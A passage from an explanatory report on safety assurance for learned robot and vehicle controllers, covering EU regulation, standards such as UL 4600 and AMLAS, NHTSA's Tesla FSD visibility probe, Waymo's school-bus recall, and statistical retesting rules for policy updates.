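This is due to change by 2 August 2028, because in July 2026 the European Union instructed the Commission to bring the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into the Machinery Regulation. Those requirements include data governance, according to a memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly. The AI Act requires training, validation and test data to be sufficiently representative for the intended purpose and to take account of the setting of use. That is close to a coverage requirement, although it sets no numerical test. EUROGIP's *Machinery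 Regulation 2023/1230* cautions that the practical effect depends on what the Commission writes.

### Standards and methods

ISO 10218:2025, the international standard for industrial robots, mainly covers measures such as protective stops and limits on speed and force. It excludes consumer products, so it doesn't apply to the cup-clearing robot.

Robots that balance need different rules, because they may fall if they lose power. In 2025, an ISO group was drafting a separate standard for them, ISO 25785-1, also for industrial use. The Machinery Regulation normally requires a machine to cut power to its motors after stopping, but it already allows a powered stop where operation requires one, provided the machine monitors and maintains the stop.

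UL 4600 and AMLAS deal with coverage more directly. UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, is aimed mainly at driverless vehicles. It requires a safety case that addresses whether the training and test data are adequate for the operating conditions, but the standard sets no pass mark.

Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York introduced AMLAS, a method for building assurance cases for learned components, in 2021. Developers write requirements for the relevance, completeness (coverage of the operating conditions), accuracy and balance of their data, then explain why the data meet them. For the cup-clearing robot, one requirement might be 50 demonstrations in each of 32 homes for every tabletop material on the sheet. Meeting it would support a claim about the listed materials, but not about any others. AMLAS is voluntary, so it binds only developers who adopt it or whose customers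 insist on it.

### Tesla's driver assistance in poor visibility

The public record of failures is better for road vehicles than for household robots, because US regulators investigate vehicle failures and publish files on them. One case concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-based driver-assistance system that a driver must supervise. A separate function is meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver.

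The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, examined nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA reports in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) that the FSD system either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare and airborne dust, or warned the driver only immediately before the crash.

Crash reports that manufacturers must file revealed the problem. The fatal crash happened in November 2023, and Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024. Tesla began developing an update to the warning function the next day, and NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2024 after four such reports. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

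In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) widened the investigation to about 3.2 million vehicles and upgraded it to an engineering analysis. The upgrade is a required step before the agency can seek a recall, according to Chakraborty's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (2026). In a letter dated 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (NHTSA, 2026), the agency asked Tesla which visibility conditions the system can't recognise and how performance compares across versions, information that a good assurance case would already contain.

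NHTSA doesn't attribute the crashes to gaps in training data or say how much of the system was learned. Tesla described version 12, released to customers in early 2024, as using a single end-to-end network on city streets, but in July 2026 NHTSA was still asking which version each crashed car had been running. The case is therefore better evidence about monitoring than about end-to-end learning.

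### Waymo vehicles and school buses

Waymo's driverless taxis stopped for school buses with flashing lights, as the law requires, but some then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces this to a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, an older feature designed to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles sometimes treated the waiting car as an obstruction and moved it on.

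Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first known event on 22 September, about a week after the release went out widely. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and Waymo installed a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November. It later recalled the software in all 3,067 vehicles. The company knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

The fix did not end the incidents. In a letter described by The Robot Report, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five incidents after Waymo had assured it that software updates would solve the problem. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

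Another incident, on 12 January 2026, involved the human fallback. The National Transportation Safety Board gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

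Waymo's recall report describes prediction and yielding as distinct functions, so engineers could trace the fault to the interaction between them. That would be much harder in a single network. The report doesn't attribute the fault to training data or state how much of the software was learned.

### What an update does to earlier evidence

The feature that made Waymo's cars move on was in the software before August, but it caused trouble only when another part of the software changed. Testing only the part that changed can miss such a fault. In an end-to-end controller, a weight update can affect any action, so testers cannot assume that any part of the policy still behaves as it did before.

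The developers of the cup-clearing robot might hope to reuse their 300 trials by showing that an update makes little difference. If $r$ is the share of tables at which the new policy fails and the old one succeeds, then

$$p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{old}} + r$$

With an old limit of 1.6% and a target of 2%, $r$ can be at most 0.4%. To show this with 95% confidence, the developers would have to run both policies at about 750 tables without finding one such case. Testing the new policy from scratch takes only 236 tables, if it fails at no more than one. The old trials therefore save no work here, but other evidence can survive:

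| What changes | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that survives |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's weights | Trials, search results and monitor thresholds | The proof of the speed limit and the survey of homes |
| The speed-limiting program | The proof, and any trials in which the new limit would alter the movement | The survey of homes |
| The operating conditions, for instance to add wobbly tables | The overall success rate | Results for the old conditions |
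| The weights, on the robot itself during use | The same evidence as for any weight update, from the first update onwards | The proof of the speed limit, if learning can't alter the program |

### A retesting rule

For every update to the weights, the developers could apply the following rule:

1. The new policy faces every failure recorded in earlier trials, searches and service, ten times each. If any of them recurs, the developers don't release the update. A fault that appears in 30% of attempts has only a 3% chance of escaping ten.
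2. The policy clears one table in each of 236 newly drawn homes, and passes if it fails at no more than one. A policy that fails at 2% of tables has just under a 5% chance of passing.
3. The developers recalibrate the monitor on recordings of the new policy and test each fallback again.
4. If the policy fails step 2, they improve it and draw new homes. They don't repeat the test in the hope of a better result.

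The rule will reject some good updates. A policy that fails at 0.5% of tables passes step 2 only about two thirds of the time. Frequent releases also give bad updates more chances to pass. If the developers tested a policy with a 2% failure rate every month for a year, it would have a 46% chance of passing at least once. Keeping that yearly risk to 5% would require testing each update at about 380 tables, still allowing at most one failure.

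Visiting hundreds of new homes for each update is expensive, but once the robot is on sale, the developers can test updates on customers' robots. They could send the update to 236 randomly chosen owners who have agreed to take part, and count the first table that each robot clears while a person watches remotely.

Even this would miss rare faults, so the developers have to keep counting failures after release and be ready to restore the old weights. If 1,000 robots together clear 5,000 tables a day, the developers might restore the old weights after any day with more than 50 failures. A policy that fails at 0.5% of tables would average 25 failures a day, and one that fails at 2% would average 100.

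The count is useful only if the robots record their failures reliably. NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting of crashes.
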